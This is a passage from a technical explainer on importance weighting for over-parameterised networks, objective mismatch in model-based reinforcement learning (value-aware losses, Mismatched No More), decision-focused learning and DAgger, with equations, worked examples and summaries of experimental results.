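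The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. They flipped the labels because the weights might have had nothing to correct in the original data, where every photograph has one right answer and the network is flexible enough to learn it. The network could still fit all the labels after the change, including the wrong ones.

They found the same pattern with text when they trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, though, the share of pairs it classified as matching took over 100 epochs to settle. People typically train BERT on a new task for three or four epochs, so they would stop while the weights still had an effect.

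Byrd and Lipton also tried three common additions to training:

- *L2 regularisation* adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. It restored part of the weights' effect, as we would expect, since it stops the parameters from growing without limit.
- *Dropout* switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, in this case half of them. It doesn't penalise large parameters, and it did not restore the effect.
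- *Batch normalisation* rescales the values inside the network using averages over each small batch of examples. A residual network, a deeper design for images, still showed some effect of the weights after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation, but not without it. Byrd and Lipton could not explain this, because the parameters in the last layer still became large.

With L2 regularisation, the effect of a given weight depends on the strength of the penalty. A density ratio of 10 therefore does not produce a fixed correction, and the developer has to tune the penalty to get the intended one. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on two-dimensional data and CIFAR-10, also found that weights have a strong effect early in training. It confirmed the difference between L2 regularisation and dropout only for balanced training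 data.

### Weights that change during training

Some methods update the weights as training proceeds. *Distributionally robust optimisation*, for example, trains a model for the worst case among a set of possible task distributions, often by repeatedly raising the weights of the groups with the highest loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that this flexibility doesn't help an over-parameterised model under certain conditions. ("ERM", empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.)

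Their argument is simplest for a linear model $\theta\cdot x$ with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

$$\theta^{(t+1)}-\theta^{(t)}=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$. Whatever the weights, the change is a combination of the input vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$. If these vectors are linearly independent, only one setting of the parameters that fits every example can be reached from the starting point by adding such combinations. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore ends at the same model.

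The training error goes to zero if each weight settles at a positive value and the learning rate is small enough. Under these conditions, Zhai and colleagues extend the result to fully connected networks by letting the layer width go to infinity. With suitable starting values, a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training. At any test input of bounded size, the difference between the outputs of networks trained with and without weights shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/4.

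Weights can still change a model's outputs if training stops early or includes an L2 penalty. For example, suppose a linear model starts with both parameters at zero and trains on two examples with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, weights $q_1$ and $q_2$, and a correct output of 1 for both. After time $t$ of training in tiny steps, the output on example $i$ is $1-e^{-q_it}$. If training instead runs to convergence with an L2 penalty of strength $\mu$, the output is $q_i/(q_i+\mu)$.

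| Training | Outputs with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Outputs with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at time 5 | 0.99 and 0.39 | 0.92 and 0.92 |
| Stop at time 100 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.83 and 0.83 |
| Penalty of 0.001 | 1.00 and 0.99 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

Here the weights affect how quickly the model learns each example, and a strong penalty makes part of the difference permanent. With a weak penalty, the model fits both examples almost perfectly, so the weights hardly matter.

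Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of this for wide networks. If a weighted network trained with a penalty reaches a training error below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of the unweighted, unpenalised network by at most about a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$. A penalty can therefore make the weights matter only if it also noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

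The theorems assume extremely wide networks, whose internal features barely change during training. For classification without a penalty, Zhai and colleagues prove the result only for linear models, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation to a network no longer holds. Practical networks learn their features, and the main evidence about them is still experimental.

### Changing the loss

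Xu, Ye and Ruan argue that weights have many effects that the long-run limit doesn't show. In their bound for linear classifiers, the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like $1/\log t$. Halving the bound means squaring the training time, so real training can stop far from the limit. The bound is smaller when the weights favour the examples closest to the boundary, and such weights sped up training in their small experiments. If no linear classifier separates the data, the weights also affect the final boundary, because some examples keep a substantial loss.

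Wang and colleagues keep the over-parameterised network and change the loss. They attribute the problem to the exponential tail of the log loss, and replace it with a loss that falls like $1/m^\alpha$ for large margins, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Since $w/m^\alpha=1/(m\,w^{-1/\alpha})^\alpha$, a weight now divides the margin by a fixed factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount, and growing parameters don't cancel it. For separable data, they prove that gradient descent brings a linear classifier to the direction that solves

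$$\min_{\|\theta\|=1}\;\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{w_i}{(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i)^\alpha}$$

among the directions that classify every example correctly. In the two-point example with $\alpha=1$, the boundary settles at −0.73 and stays there.

But the density ratio isn't necessarily the right weight for this loss. Wang and colleagues study a case in which one class has $\tau$ times as many training examples as the other, while the task has equal numbers of both. Their guarantee of low error requires weighting the rare class about $\tau^3$ times as heavily as the common one, whereas the density ratio would weight it only $\tau$ times as heavily. For a 10 to 1 imbalance, that is a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. The maximum-margin classifier in this setting is wrong on at least one eighth of the task's inputs when the imbalance is severe enough.

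They then trained networks until they fitted every training example. One data set had ten times as many cats as dogs, and the other had portraits in which hair colour was correlated with sex. On both, networks trained with the weighted new loss were more accurate than those trained with the weighted log loss, and raising the weights to a power above 1 improved accuracy further. So over-parameterised networks can respond to weights, but the developer has to tune the power, much as Byrd and Lipton's networks required tuning the L2 penalty. On the cat and dog images, a rival loss that adjusts the network's scores by class was about 2 percentage points better after a thorough search of its settings.

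### Estimating weights from learned features

So far we have assumed that the weights are known. For images, methods such as kernel mean matching often estimate them badly from raw pixels, and need a network to turn each image into more useful features first. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is circular, because good weights require good features, but a network trained without those weights learns features suited to the training distribution.

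Their solution, *dynamic importance weighting*, alternates between the two. It needs a small set of labelled examples from the task distribution. At each step, the program:

1. runs the current network on a batch of training examples and a batch of task examples, and computes their losses;
2. uses kernel mean matching to choose weights that make the weighted training losses resemble the task losses;
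3. holds those weights fixed and updates the network on the weighted training loss.

The next step computes new weights with the updated network. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), which uses a similar alternation, explains that the weights must stay fixed while the network is updated because training could otherwise reduce the loss by setting every weight to zero.

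The method worked well when Fang and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels. Kernel mean matching on the raw images led to 44% accuracy on the test set, and weights based on the losses of a network trained beforehand led to 76%. Dynamic weighting reached 80%. It did much less when they changed only how common the classes were. In one test on pictures of clothing, two of the ten classes had 100 or 200 times fewer training examples than the rest:

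| Weights | Accuracy at 100 to 1 | Accuracy at 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 83.5% | 79.1% |
| True density ratios | 83.3% | 80.2% |
| Dynamic | 84.0% | 81.4% |

The standard deviations between runs were one to two percentage points. Even the true ratios did hardly better than equal weights, as we would expect if the network can fit all its training data. The larger gains with wrong labels don't contradict this, because the earlier argument applies to weights that stay positive, and dynamic weighting gave most of the mislabelled images weights near zero, which practically removes them from the training set. But removing wrong labels is a different task from correcting covariate shift, so these experiments are weak evidence that the method would help with covariate shift.

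The original method is slow because it solves a full optimisation problem for every batch, even though the solution is out of date after the network's next update. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, instead adjust each example's previous weight in a few small steps, usually one. This cut the time per epoch by 20–75% on small data sets and by more than 95% on ImageNet-1K, a large image collection on which the original method was too slow to finish training. With 40% of the ImageNet labels wrong, four versions of the new method reached 63–66% accuracy, compared with 58% for equal weights. These experiments again covered only wrong labels and changes in how common the classes are.

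### Reweighting or resampling

Instead of multiplying an example's loss by 5 (reweighting), a developer can show the example to the network five times as often (resampling). Both methods have the same average effect on a training step. However, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) report in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that resampling works better with *stochastic gradient descent*, which updates the parameters using one example or a small batch at a time. They attribute the difference to the stability of training.

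In the earlier two-region example, training is less stable with weighting than with resampling. The model is a single constant, currently 5, and the next example comes from region B, where the correct output is 10 and the weight is 5. Suppose an unweighted step moves the constant halfway to the correct output, to 7.5. The weighted step is five times as large and moves it to 17.5, far past 10. Resampling instead draws examples from region B more often and takes the smaller step each time. The average squared fluctuation stays bounded for learning rates up to 2 with resampling, but only up to 0.72 with weighting.

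Repeating examples doesn't avoid the maximum-margin problem, because copies don't move the boundary. Discarding examples from the common class can move it. Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of one class clearly changed the network's predictions, and that weighting the loss to compensate didn't reverse the change. They suggest discarding examples as an alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, discarding examples competed strongly with more complicated methods.

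### When weights still matter

If training reaches a minimum of the weighted loss, the weighted gradients of the individual losses add up to zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)=0$$

When a network fits the data perfectly under squared error, every example's gradient is zero, so the equation holds for any weights. If the gradients are not zero, they must cancel at the minimum, and changing the weights generally moves it. This happens when the network has limited capacity, as the small surrogates in Yin and Li's experiments do. It also happens in regression when noisy labels give similar inputs conflicting outputs, or when there are more examples than the network can fit exactly. Whether a network is over-parameterised therefore depends on its data as well as its size.

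A strong L2 penalty also keeps the individual gradients from vanishing, while early stopping ends training before they vanish. Both let the weights affect what the network learns, but neither guarantees better results on the task. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, early stopping improved weighted training with both losses. But Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies of real-world shifts in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training, even with early stopping.

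## How can training be weighted toward a task whose inputs depend on the model?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *model-based* agent also trains a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and uses it to plan. Developers usually train this model to predict single steps as accurately as possible on the data collected so far, because they expect better predictions to bring more reward. But the agent's plans determine which states it visits, so changing the model also changes the inputs on which its accuracy matters.

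Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether more accurate models do earn more reward. They used PETS, an algorithm that simulates many action sequences with the model, carries out the first action of the best one and then plans again. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each model they computed the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the true next states, and the average reward over ten runs. Lambert and colleagues found these correlations between the two:

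| Data used to measure accuracy | Cartpole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs of PETS itself | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Points from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0.59 means accuracy accounts for about a third of the variation in reward. In cartpole, the correlation disappears when the test data cover the whole state space, as we would expect if only accuracy near the task's states matters. Half-cheetah fits this explanation less well, because its accuracy on expert runs has almost no correlation with reward. Its rewards fell into two clusters, which Lambert and colleagues link to a failure in early trials that the half-cheetah couldn't recover from.

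Accuracy on the agent's own runs doesn't guarantee a high reward either. Lambert and colleagues took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 out of a possible 180 and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering the log-likelihood on data from PETS runs. Changing that layer, which holds about 1% of the parameters, cut the reward to 98 while the log-likelihood rose slightly. Since they deliberately searched for a bad model, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. The test data also came from earlier runs, and the altered model may have led the cart to states that those data don't cover.

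### Weighting by distance from a good run

As a first remedy, Lambert and colleagues weighted the training examples by how close they were to an expert's run. They generated 25 million random cartpole transitions and computed the distance $d(x)$ from each one to the nearest of 200 points on the run. The weight was

$$\omega(x)=c\,e^{-d(x)}$$

where the constant $c$ makes the weight 1 on the run itself. They then trained models on between 10 and 2,500 of these transitions, drawn from narrower or wider regions around the run. Weighting increased the reward when the training set was small, but made the results more variable when it was larger. The project's web page, *mbrl mismatch*, puts the gain at training sets of fewer than about 1,000 transitions. Each setting there is an average over 25 models.

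Focusing training too closely on the expert's run made control worse. PETS chooses its actions partly at random, so the cart strays from that run, and the model also needs to be accurate in the surrounding states.

They also considered weighting each state by its reward, which the developer can look up without an expert. But reward is often highest at the goal, so this would put too little weight on the states the agent must pass through to get there.

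Weighting by distance requires an optimal run, and a developer who already has one has little need for the model. Lambert and colleagues suggest estimating the run and the weights together during training. Yin and Li's algorithm is similar but uses the current model's run instead of the expert's.

### Weights from the model's own run

Yin and Li assume a fixed set of training examples with exact labels, and a task algorithm that the developer can run but need not be able to differentiate. Their training procedure has six steps:

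1. Fit the model by minimising the ordinary mean squared error.
2. Run the task with the current model and record the algorithm support, $s_1,\dots,s_J$.
3. Estimate the model's error at each support point from its errors on nearby training examples.
4. Give large weights to the training examples near the support, especially near the points with large estimated errors.
5. Train the model briefly with these weights held fixed.
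6. Repeat from step 2 until the largest estimated error stops changing, then keep the version of the model for which it was lowest.

The procedure measures closeness with a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 when two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\epsilon$ sets how fast it falls:

$$\kappa(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\epsilon^2}$$

The same kernel gives a kernel density estimate of the training data, $\hat\rho(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i}\kappa(x,x_i)$, up to a constant that cancels later.

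Step 3 is necessary because the support points have no labels. Let $e_i$ be the model's squared error on training example $i$. The estimated error at $s_j$ is a weighted average of these errors:

$$\hat e_j=\frac{\sum_i e_i\,\kappa(x_i,s_j)/\hat\rho(x_i)}{\sum_i \kappa(x_i,s_j)/\hat\rho(x_i)}$$

Dividing by $\hat\rho(x_i)$ stops the more densely sampled side of the neighbourhood from dominating the average.

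Each support point then gets an emphasis that depends on how its estimated error compares with the average over the run, $\bar e$:

$$\omega_j=J\,\frac{e^{M\hat e_j/\bar e}}{\sum_k e^{M\hat e_k/\bar e}}+\omega_0$$

A larger $M$ concentrates training on the points with the largest estimated errors, while $\omega_0$ ensures that every point gets some emphasis. In the experiments, $M$ is 10 and $\omega_0$ is 0.5. Suppose a run has four support points, three with an estimated error of 1 and one with 1.1. The emphasis is about 1.2 on each of the first three and 2.4 on the fourth, so a point with a 10% larger error gets twice the emphasis. If the fourth point's error is 2, that point gets nine times as much emphasis as each of the others. Without $\omega_0$, it would get about 3,000 times as much.

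The weight of training example $i$ combines these quantities:

$$m_i\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\hat\rho(x_i)}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\omega_j\,\alpha_j\,\kappa(x_i,s_j)$$

Without $\omega_j$ and $\alpha_j$, this would estimate the ordinary density ratio. The factor $\alpha_j$ is one over the density of support points around $s_j$. If 90 of a run's 100 points lie close together, $\alpha_j$ keeps them from outweighing the other ten. The weights therefore depend much less on how often the run visits a region than on how wrong the model seems to be there. This fits the aim of reducing the maximum error, which limits the error of the whole run under the earlier trajectory bound.

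Finally, the procedure rescales the weights to average 1. A very bad model can produce a run far from all the training data, where the kernel is almost zero. Without the rescaling, every weight would then be close to zero, and so would the training loss, making the bad model look excellent.

Because the weights depend on the parameters, the gradient of the weighted loss has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\frac1N\sum_i m_i\,e_i=\frac1N\sum_i m_i\,\nabla_\theta e_i+\frac1N\sum_i e_i\,\nabla_\theta m_i$$

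Step 5 uses only the sum with $\nabla_\theta e_i$. Computing $\nabla_\theta m_i$ would mean differentiating through the entire task, which can take a lot of computation or be impossible. Without this gradient, an update that makes the model more accurate on the old run may lead the next run to different inputs, where the model may not be accurate.

Each round of training is short because long training would fix the worst support point but let the errors at others grow, and the next round might undo the improvement. The procedure begins with small steps and few passes through the data, and allows more passes when the largest estimated error has fallen. After many successful rounds, it switches to Adam, a faster optimiser, but restores the previous parameters if the largest estimated error rises.

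### Tests on three scientific tasks

Yin and Li compared this method with ordinary least squares on three tasks, using 100,000 training examples and 20 random seeds.

In the Lorenz experiment, a network with 128 or 1,024 hidden neurons learned to predict one time step from inputs spread evenly over a box. The task was to predict 25, 50 or 100 steps from one chosen starting point. In most cases, the weighted model's trajectory was on average closer to the true one than the least-squares model's. The least-squares model's error grew with the number of steps, and the weighted model generally did better at 100 steps.

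Yin and Li also tried two weighting schemes that ignore the task, to see whether reweighting of any kind would help. A quarter of the inputs in the data came from near the true trajectory. One scheme weighted each example by $1/\hat\rho(x_i)$, which makes the training data behave as if they covered the space evenly. The other weighted each example by the model's squared error on it. Neither improved the predicted trajectory, which is good evidence that the gain comes from using the task's inputs.

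In the pendulum task, the program had all the equations except the formula for the pendulum's angular acceleration, which it learned from data. It then had to choose 20 pushes on the cart that would bring the pendulum upright within one unit of time while keeping the cart in place. The algorithm support was the 200 inputs along the final planned motion, excluding inputs the program tried while searching for the plan. Yin and Li applied the chosen pushes to the true system and measured how much worse they performed than the best possible pushes.

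With a network of eight hidden neurons, the motion planned using the least-squares model differed visibly from the pendulum's actual motion. With the weighted model, the planned and actual motions looked identical in the example shown. The weighted model's advantage shrank for wider networks.

The third task was to find a *minimum energy path*, the easiest route between two energy minima, in the three-coordinate landscape from the first section. A standard algorithm, the string method, starts with a chain of points between the minima. It moves each point slightly downhill according to the model, spaces the points evenly again, and repeats until the chain settles. The final points are the algorithm support. Yin and Li varied the temperature of the simulated training data and the share of examples taken from near the true path. The weighted model had a smaller maximum error on its support in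 most cases and usually found a more accurate path. The gain was larger when fewer examples came from near the path. But a smaller maximum error didn't always mean a proportionally better path, so the quantity that the method minimises is only a rough guide to success on this task.

### What the method needs from the data

Yin and Li assume that the training data cover the true run and every run that occurs during training. The first model's run also has to be roughly right. In the bent-line example, the constant model's run crosses zero, so the first weights would be higher for some negative inputs that the true run never reaches.

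Estimating errors from neighbours also requires many neighbours, which limits the method to inputs with few coordinates. The inputs in all three tests have three coordinates. In the Lorenz test, the box is 50 units wide in each direction, and the kernel that estimates errors has width 1. By the effective-sample-size formula, each estimated error is based on the equivalent of about 13 equally weighted examples on average. With six coordinates, a box of the same width and the same number of examples, that average would fall to about 0.002. A wider kernel would include more examples, but their errors would be a poorer guide to the error at the support point.

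Label noise would add to every $e_i$. In a region with noisier labels, the estimated error would stay high however good the model was, so that region would keep getting extra weight. Yin and Li's theory could in principle include noise, but they leave that to later work.

The method would also fail for a large network that fits every training example exactly. Each $e_i$ would be zero, so the estimated errors would be zero even where the network was badly wrong between examples.

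Finally, the trained model suits one task. In the Lorenz test, each model was trained for a single starting point, and another would require a new round of training. That may be worthwhile for a chemist who needs one reaction path, but less so for someone who wants a general simulator.

### How often an input occurs and how much an error there costs

A density ratio weights inputs by how often the task uses them, while Yin and Li's weights depend mostly on the size of the model's error. Neither measures how an error at a given input affects the final result. If each step of a trajectory multiplies existing errors by 1.1, an error made in the first of 100 steps is about 12,500 times larger by the end, while an equal error made in the last step does not grow.

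If the task distribution is fixed and a squared error at input $x$ costs $c(x)$ per unit, the expected cost is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}\,[\,c(x)\,\ell_\theta(x)\,]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\,[\,w(x)\,c(x)\,\ell_\theta(x)\,]$$

so the right weight is the density ratio times the cost. Suppose a delivery robot spends 98% of its time on open floor, where $c$ is 1, and 2% beside a staircase, where $c$ is 500. The staircase then deserves about ten times as much total weight as the floor (0.02 × 500 = 10, against 0.98). Frequency alone would give it about a fiftieth as much. This is true even if the training data contain floor and staircase in exactly the right proportions, so cost can justify weighting without any distribution mismatch.

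The difficulty is that $c(x)$ is usually unknown, and in reinforcement learning it changes as the agent improves. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 46 papers that try to align the training of the model with the agent's reward. They sorted the methods into four groups:

- *Distribution correction* weights data to make up for a mismatch, usually between the policy that collected the data and the current one.
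- *Value equivalence* trains the model to give correct estimates of future reward, even if it predicts the wrong states.
- *Control as inference* treats learning the model and choosing actions as one problem of probability, often with a single objective for both.
- *Differentiable planning* adjusts the model by differentiating through the planning procedure.

Most distribution-correction methods weight training examples by frequency. An agent's data come from many earlier versions of its policy, and one of the reviewed papers found that a model trained equally on all the data was less accurate on the newest data than overall. Transition Occupancy Matching (TOM) gives more weight to the transitions that the current policy is likely to produce. It uses a classifier and an auxiliary value function to estimate how likely they are.

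Training can also weight the simulated data. A method called DAM generates runs with the learned model and weights each run by how likely it is in the real environment. A run's weight is the product of one weight per step, so its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If the steps are independent and each step's weight has an expected square of 1.05, the expected square of the weight of a 100-step run is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130, and the effective sample size is less than 1% of the number of runs.

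### Training the model for its effect on value

The usual justification for training a dynamics model for accuracy is a bound on how far its estimate of the total reward can be from the truth. Let $\gamma$ be the *discount factor*, a number below 1 that reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay. In the version that Wei and colleagues give, for a policy that is the same as the one that collected the data, the error in the estimated total is at most

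$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step and $\varepsilon$ limits the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true dynamics. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the total reward can't exceed 100. To guarantee an estimate within 10 of the truth, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about $5\times10^{-7}$. A misspecified model may never be that accurate, so the bound offers little reassurance in practice.

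*Value-aware model learning*, which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from the way the agent uses the model. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. An agent compares actions by adding the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next state, so the model affects its choice only through that average. Wei and colleagues write the training loss as

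$$\min_{\hat M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\;\max_{V}\,\Big|\,V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s''\sim\hat M(\cdot\mid s,a)}\,V(s'')\,\Big|^2$$

Here $\hat M$ is the model, $s'$ is the real next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $s''$ is the predicted one. Because the true value function $V$ is unknown, the loss uses the worst case over a set of possible value functions. This makes the optimisation hard, so a later version uses the agent's current estimate of $V$ instead.

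For example, suppose a state has two coordinates, a robot's position with variance 1 and the brightness of a background television with variance 4. The value is ten times the position and doesn't depend on the television. If a small model can predict only one coordinate, predicting the brightness gives the lower mean squared error, 1 instead of 4. But the mean squared error in the value is then 100, whereas it would be 0 if the model predicted the position.

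For small errors, the change in value is approximately the gradient of $V$ times the error in the predicted state. A standard inequality then gives

$$\big(V(s'')-V(s')\big)^2\;\lesssim\;n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_k}\Big)^2\,(s''_k-s'_k)^2$$

for a state with $n$ coordinates. The right-hand side is an ordinary squared error with a separate weight for each coordinate, equal to the squared slope of the value. A method called VaGradM is based on this approximation. It keeps the model's predictions near the real next states, where the estimated values are more reliable. The simpler value-aware loss has no such restraint, and can become enormous early in training if the model predicts states whose values the agent has estimated badly.

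Wei and colleagues collect evidence similar to Yin and Li's. With large networks, VaGradM produced much the same models as maximum likelihood. It did better than maximum likelihood when the networks had fewer layers or the state included irrelevant coordinates. A related method, which trains the model to give correct updates to the policy, did better than maximum likelihood on a simple control problem with irrelevant coordinates but worse without them. In the more realistic MuJoCo simulator, it matched maximum likelihood with or without them.

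Value prediction can also work at large scale. MuZero, a game-playing program that trains its model to predict values and rewards, outperformed earlier leading programs in Go, chess and shogi, according to Wei and colleagues. TD-MPC, which also predicts its own internal description of the next state, beat the previous best methods over 104 control tasks. Both programs differ from the methods they beat in other ways, so these results don't show how much the loss contributed.

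Tests in MuJoCo compare weighting by frequency with weighting by how much errors matter more directly. TOM, which weights by frequency, did significantly better than VaGradM, which weights by how much errors matter, in all but one environment. This is only one comparison, run by TOM's developers, but it suggests that a theoretically better weight can be less useful if it depends on a poor estimate of value.

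A value-aware loss can penalize a correct model for having random outputs. Suppose the real next state has a value of 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the loss compares the value of one real next state with that of one randomly drawn prediction, the correct model has an expected squared error of 50, while a model that always predicts a state of value 5 has an error of 25. Training would therefore favor the model without randomness. Averaging the value over the model's predictions before comparing, as in the loss above, gives both models an error of 25, so the loss no longer favors the wrong model, but it doesn't favor the correct one either. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) is a more recent paper on value-aware training for probabilistic models.

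### One objective for the model and the policy

A value-aware loss still trains the model and the policy separately. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains both with one objective. This objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the true expected reward, so raising it raises the policy's guaranteed minimum performance.

Let $p(\tau)$ be the probability of a run $\tau$ in the real environment, $q(\tau)$ its probability under the model, and $R(\tau)$ its total reward, which has to be positive. Importance weighting turns an average over real runs into one over simulated runs. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

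$$\log\mathbb{E}_{p}[R(\tau)]=\log\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}R(\tau)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\log R(\tau)+\log\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\Big]$$

The second logarithm penalises runs that are more likely under the model than in reality. Since $p$ is unknown, a classifier trained to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones estimates this term.

The model that maximises the bound is more optimistic than the true one, with each run's probability proportional to $p(\tau)R(\tau)$. Suppose a run earns 1 or 3 with equal probability, so that the true average is 2. The optimistic model gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. The average reward under this model is 2.5, which is too high, but the bound, which includes the penalty, is exactly $\log 2$. With the true model, the bound is only $\log\sqrt3$, which corresponds to a reward of about 1.73. The version that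 Eysenbach and colleagues use may be looser for tasks with many steps.

On a small grid where the agent's moves sometimes went in the wrong direction, the optimistic model predicted that these stray moves would lead towards the goal, and the agent learned faster than one trained by a standard method with the correct model. In another test, the model had to make the same prediction for every square in a 3 × 3 block, so it couldn't represent the obstacles accurately. The penalty kept the agent away from the squares where the model was wrong. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed the penalty, the agent tried to walk through a wall and never reached the goal.

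In the robot tasks, however, the penalty made results worse because it discouraged the agent from exploring states that the model didn't yet predict well. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore kept the new objective for the model but trained the policy on the ordinary reward, so the guarantee no longer holds. On three running and hopping tasks, this version did about as well as MBPO, a leading method that trains its model by maximum likelihood. On four tasks with a robot hand, it beat MBPO every time and beat a method without a model twice. Value-aware model learning did poorly on one of the hand tasks.

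These results support the new way to train the model more than the shared objective, which the robot experiments no longer used. Eysenbach and colleagues think the gain on the hand tasks probably came from more accurate predictions. Training the model to make predictions that the classifier can't distinguish from real data may suit the complicated contacts between fingers and objects better than maximum likelihood does.

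### Training through the decision

*Decision-focused learning* applies the same idea outside reinforcement learning. As Wei and colleagues define it, a model predicts the parameters of an optimisation problem, which a program then solves. The training loss measures the quality of the solution instead of the accuracy of the predictions.

For example, suppose a navigation program has to choose between two roads that really take 10 and 12 minutes:

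| Model | Predicted times | Mean squared error | Chosen road | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 and 22 | 100 | First | 0 |
| B | 11.5 and 11 | 1.6 | Second | 2 |

Model B's predictions are far more accurate, but only model A leads to the right choice. The minutes lost are called the *regret*. Ordinary gradient descent can't minimise the regret, because a small change in a prediction usually doesn't change the chosen road. Lowering model B's first prediction from 11.5 to 11.4 doesn't change the regret, which drops to zero once the prediction falls below 11. Developers therefore need a smoother substitute for the regret, or a planner whose choices change gradually.

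Differentiable planning does this for sequences of decisions, so it computes the kind of gradient that Yin and Li leave out. One method, Optimal Model Design, adjusts the model so that the values an agent would learn from it are consistent with real experience. It finds the gradient by differentiating the condition that those values satisfy once learning has finished, instead of working backwards through every step of the learning. Wei and colleagues report that it beat maximum likelihood in cartpole and one MuJoCo task when the model was small or the state contained distracting coordinates. Another method, which differentiates through a search for good action sequences, matched the Dreamer algorithm on two MuJoCo tasks with about a tenth of the data. These are small tests, and Lambert and colleagues wrote in 2020 that methods of this type had proved hard to scale to complex systems.

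## Where should new training data be collected?

The weighting methods described so far work with a fixed set of examples. Often, though, a developer can get the correct output for a new input by asking an expert, running a slow calculation or doing an experiment. The developer can then add examples where they are needed for the task, including regions where the old data had none to reweight. Each label takes time or money, so the developer has to decide which inputs to label.

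### Labelling the states the model reaches

In imitation learning, Ross and colleagues proposed to label the states that the learner itself visits. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer records the states and the expert's actions.
2. A training program fits a policy to all the data collected so far.
3. The developer runs this policy and records the states it reaches.
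4. The expert says what the right action would have been in each of those states.
5. The developer adds these pairs to the data and goes back to step 2.

If a learned driving policy drifts towards the edge of the road, the next training set includes views from the edge, each paired with the steering that corrects the drift. In early rounds, the expert can take over part of the time so that a poor policy doesn't spend the whole run in useless states. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest version, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often works best. After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

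The quadratic bound for behaviour cloning uses an error rate measured on the expert's states. DAgger aims for a low error rate on the policy's own states, and this changes how the extra cost grows with the horizon $H$. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert, averaged over the states that $\pi$ reaches. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

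$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,H\,\varepsilon_\pi$$

To see why, consider runs in which the policy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. The expert takes every step when $t=0$, and the policy does when $t=H$. Raising $t$ by one changes who acts at a single step, and the state at that step comes from the policy's distribution. This adds at most $u$ to the total loss, and only when the two disagree. Summing over the $H$ changes gives the bound.

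Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, the error rate is 0.1%, and the expert can undo any mistake at a total cost of 5. Then the bound on the extra cost is 5. With the same error rate on the expert's states, the quadratic bound is 1,000, the cost of failing at every step. But if a mistake can be impossible to undo, as when a car goes off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the new bound is quadratic too.

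It remains to show that DAgger finds a policy with a small $\varepsilon_\pi$. Write $\ell_i(\pi)$ for the loss of a policy on the states collected in round $i$, and $\hat\pi_i$ for the policy that produced those states. Ross and colleagues use a result from *online learning*, the theory of making repeated decisions when the losses become known only afterwards:

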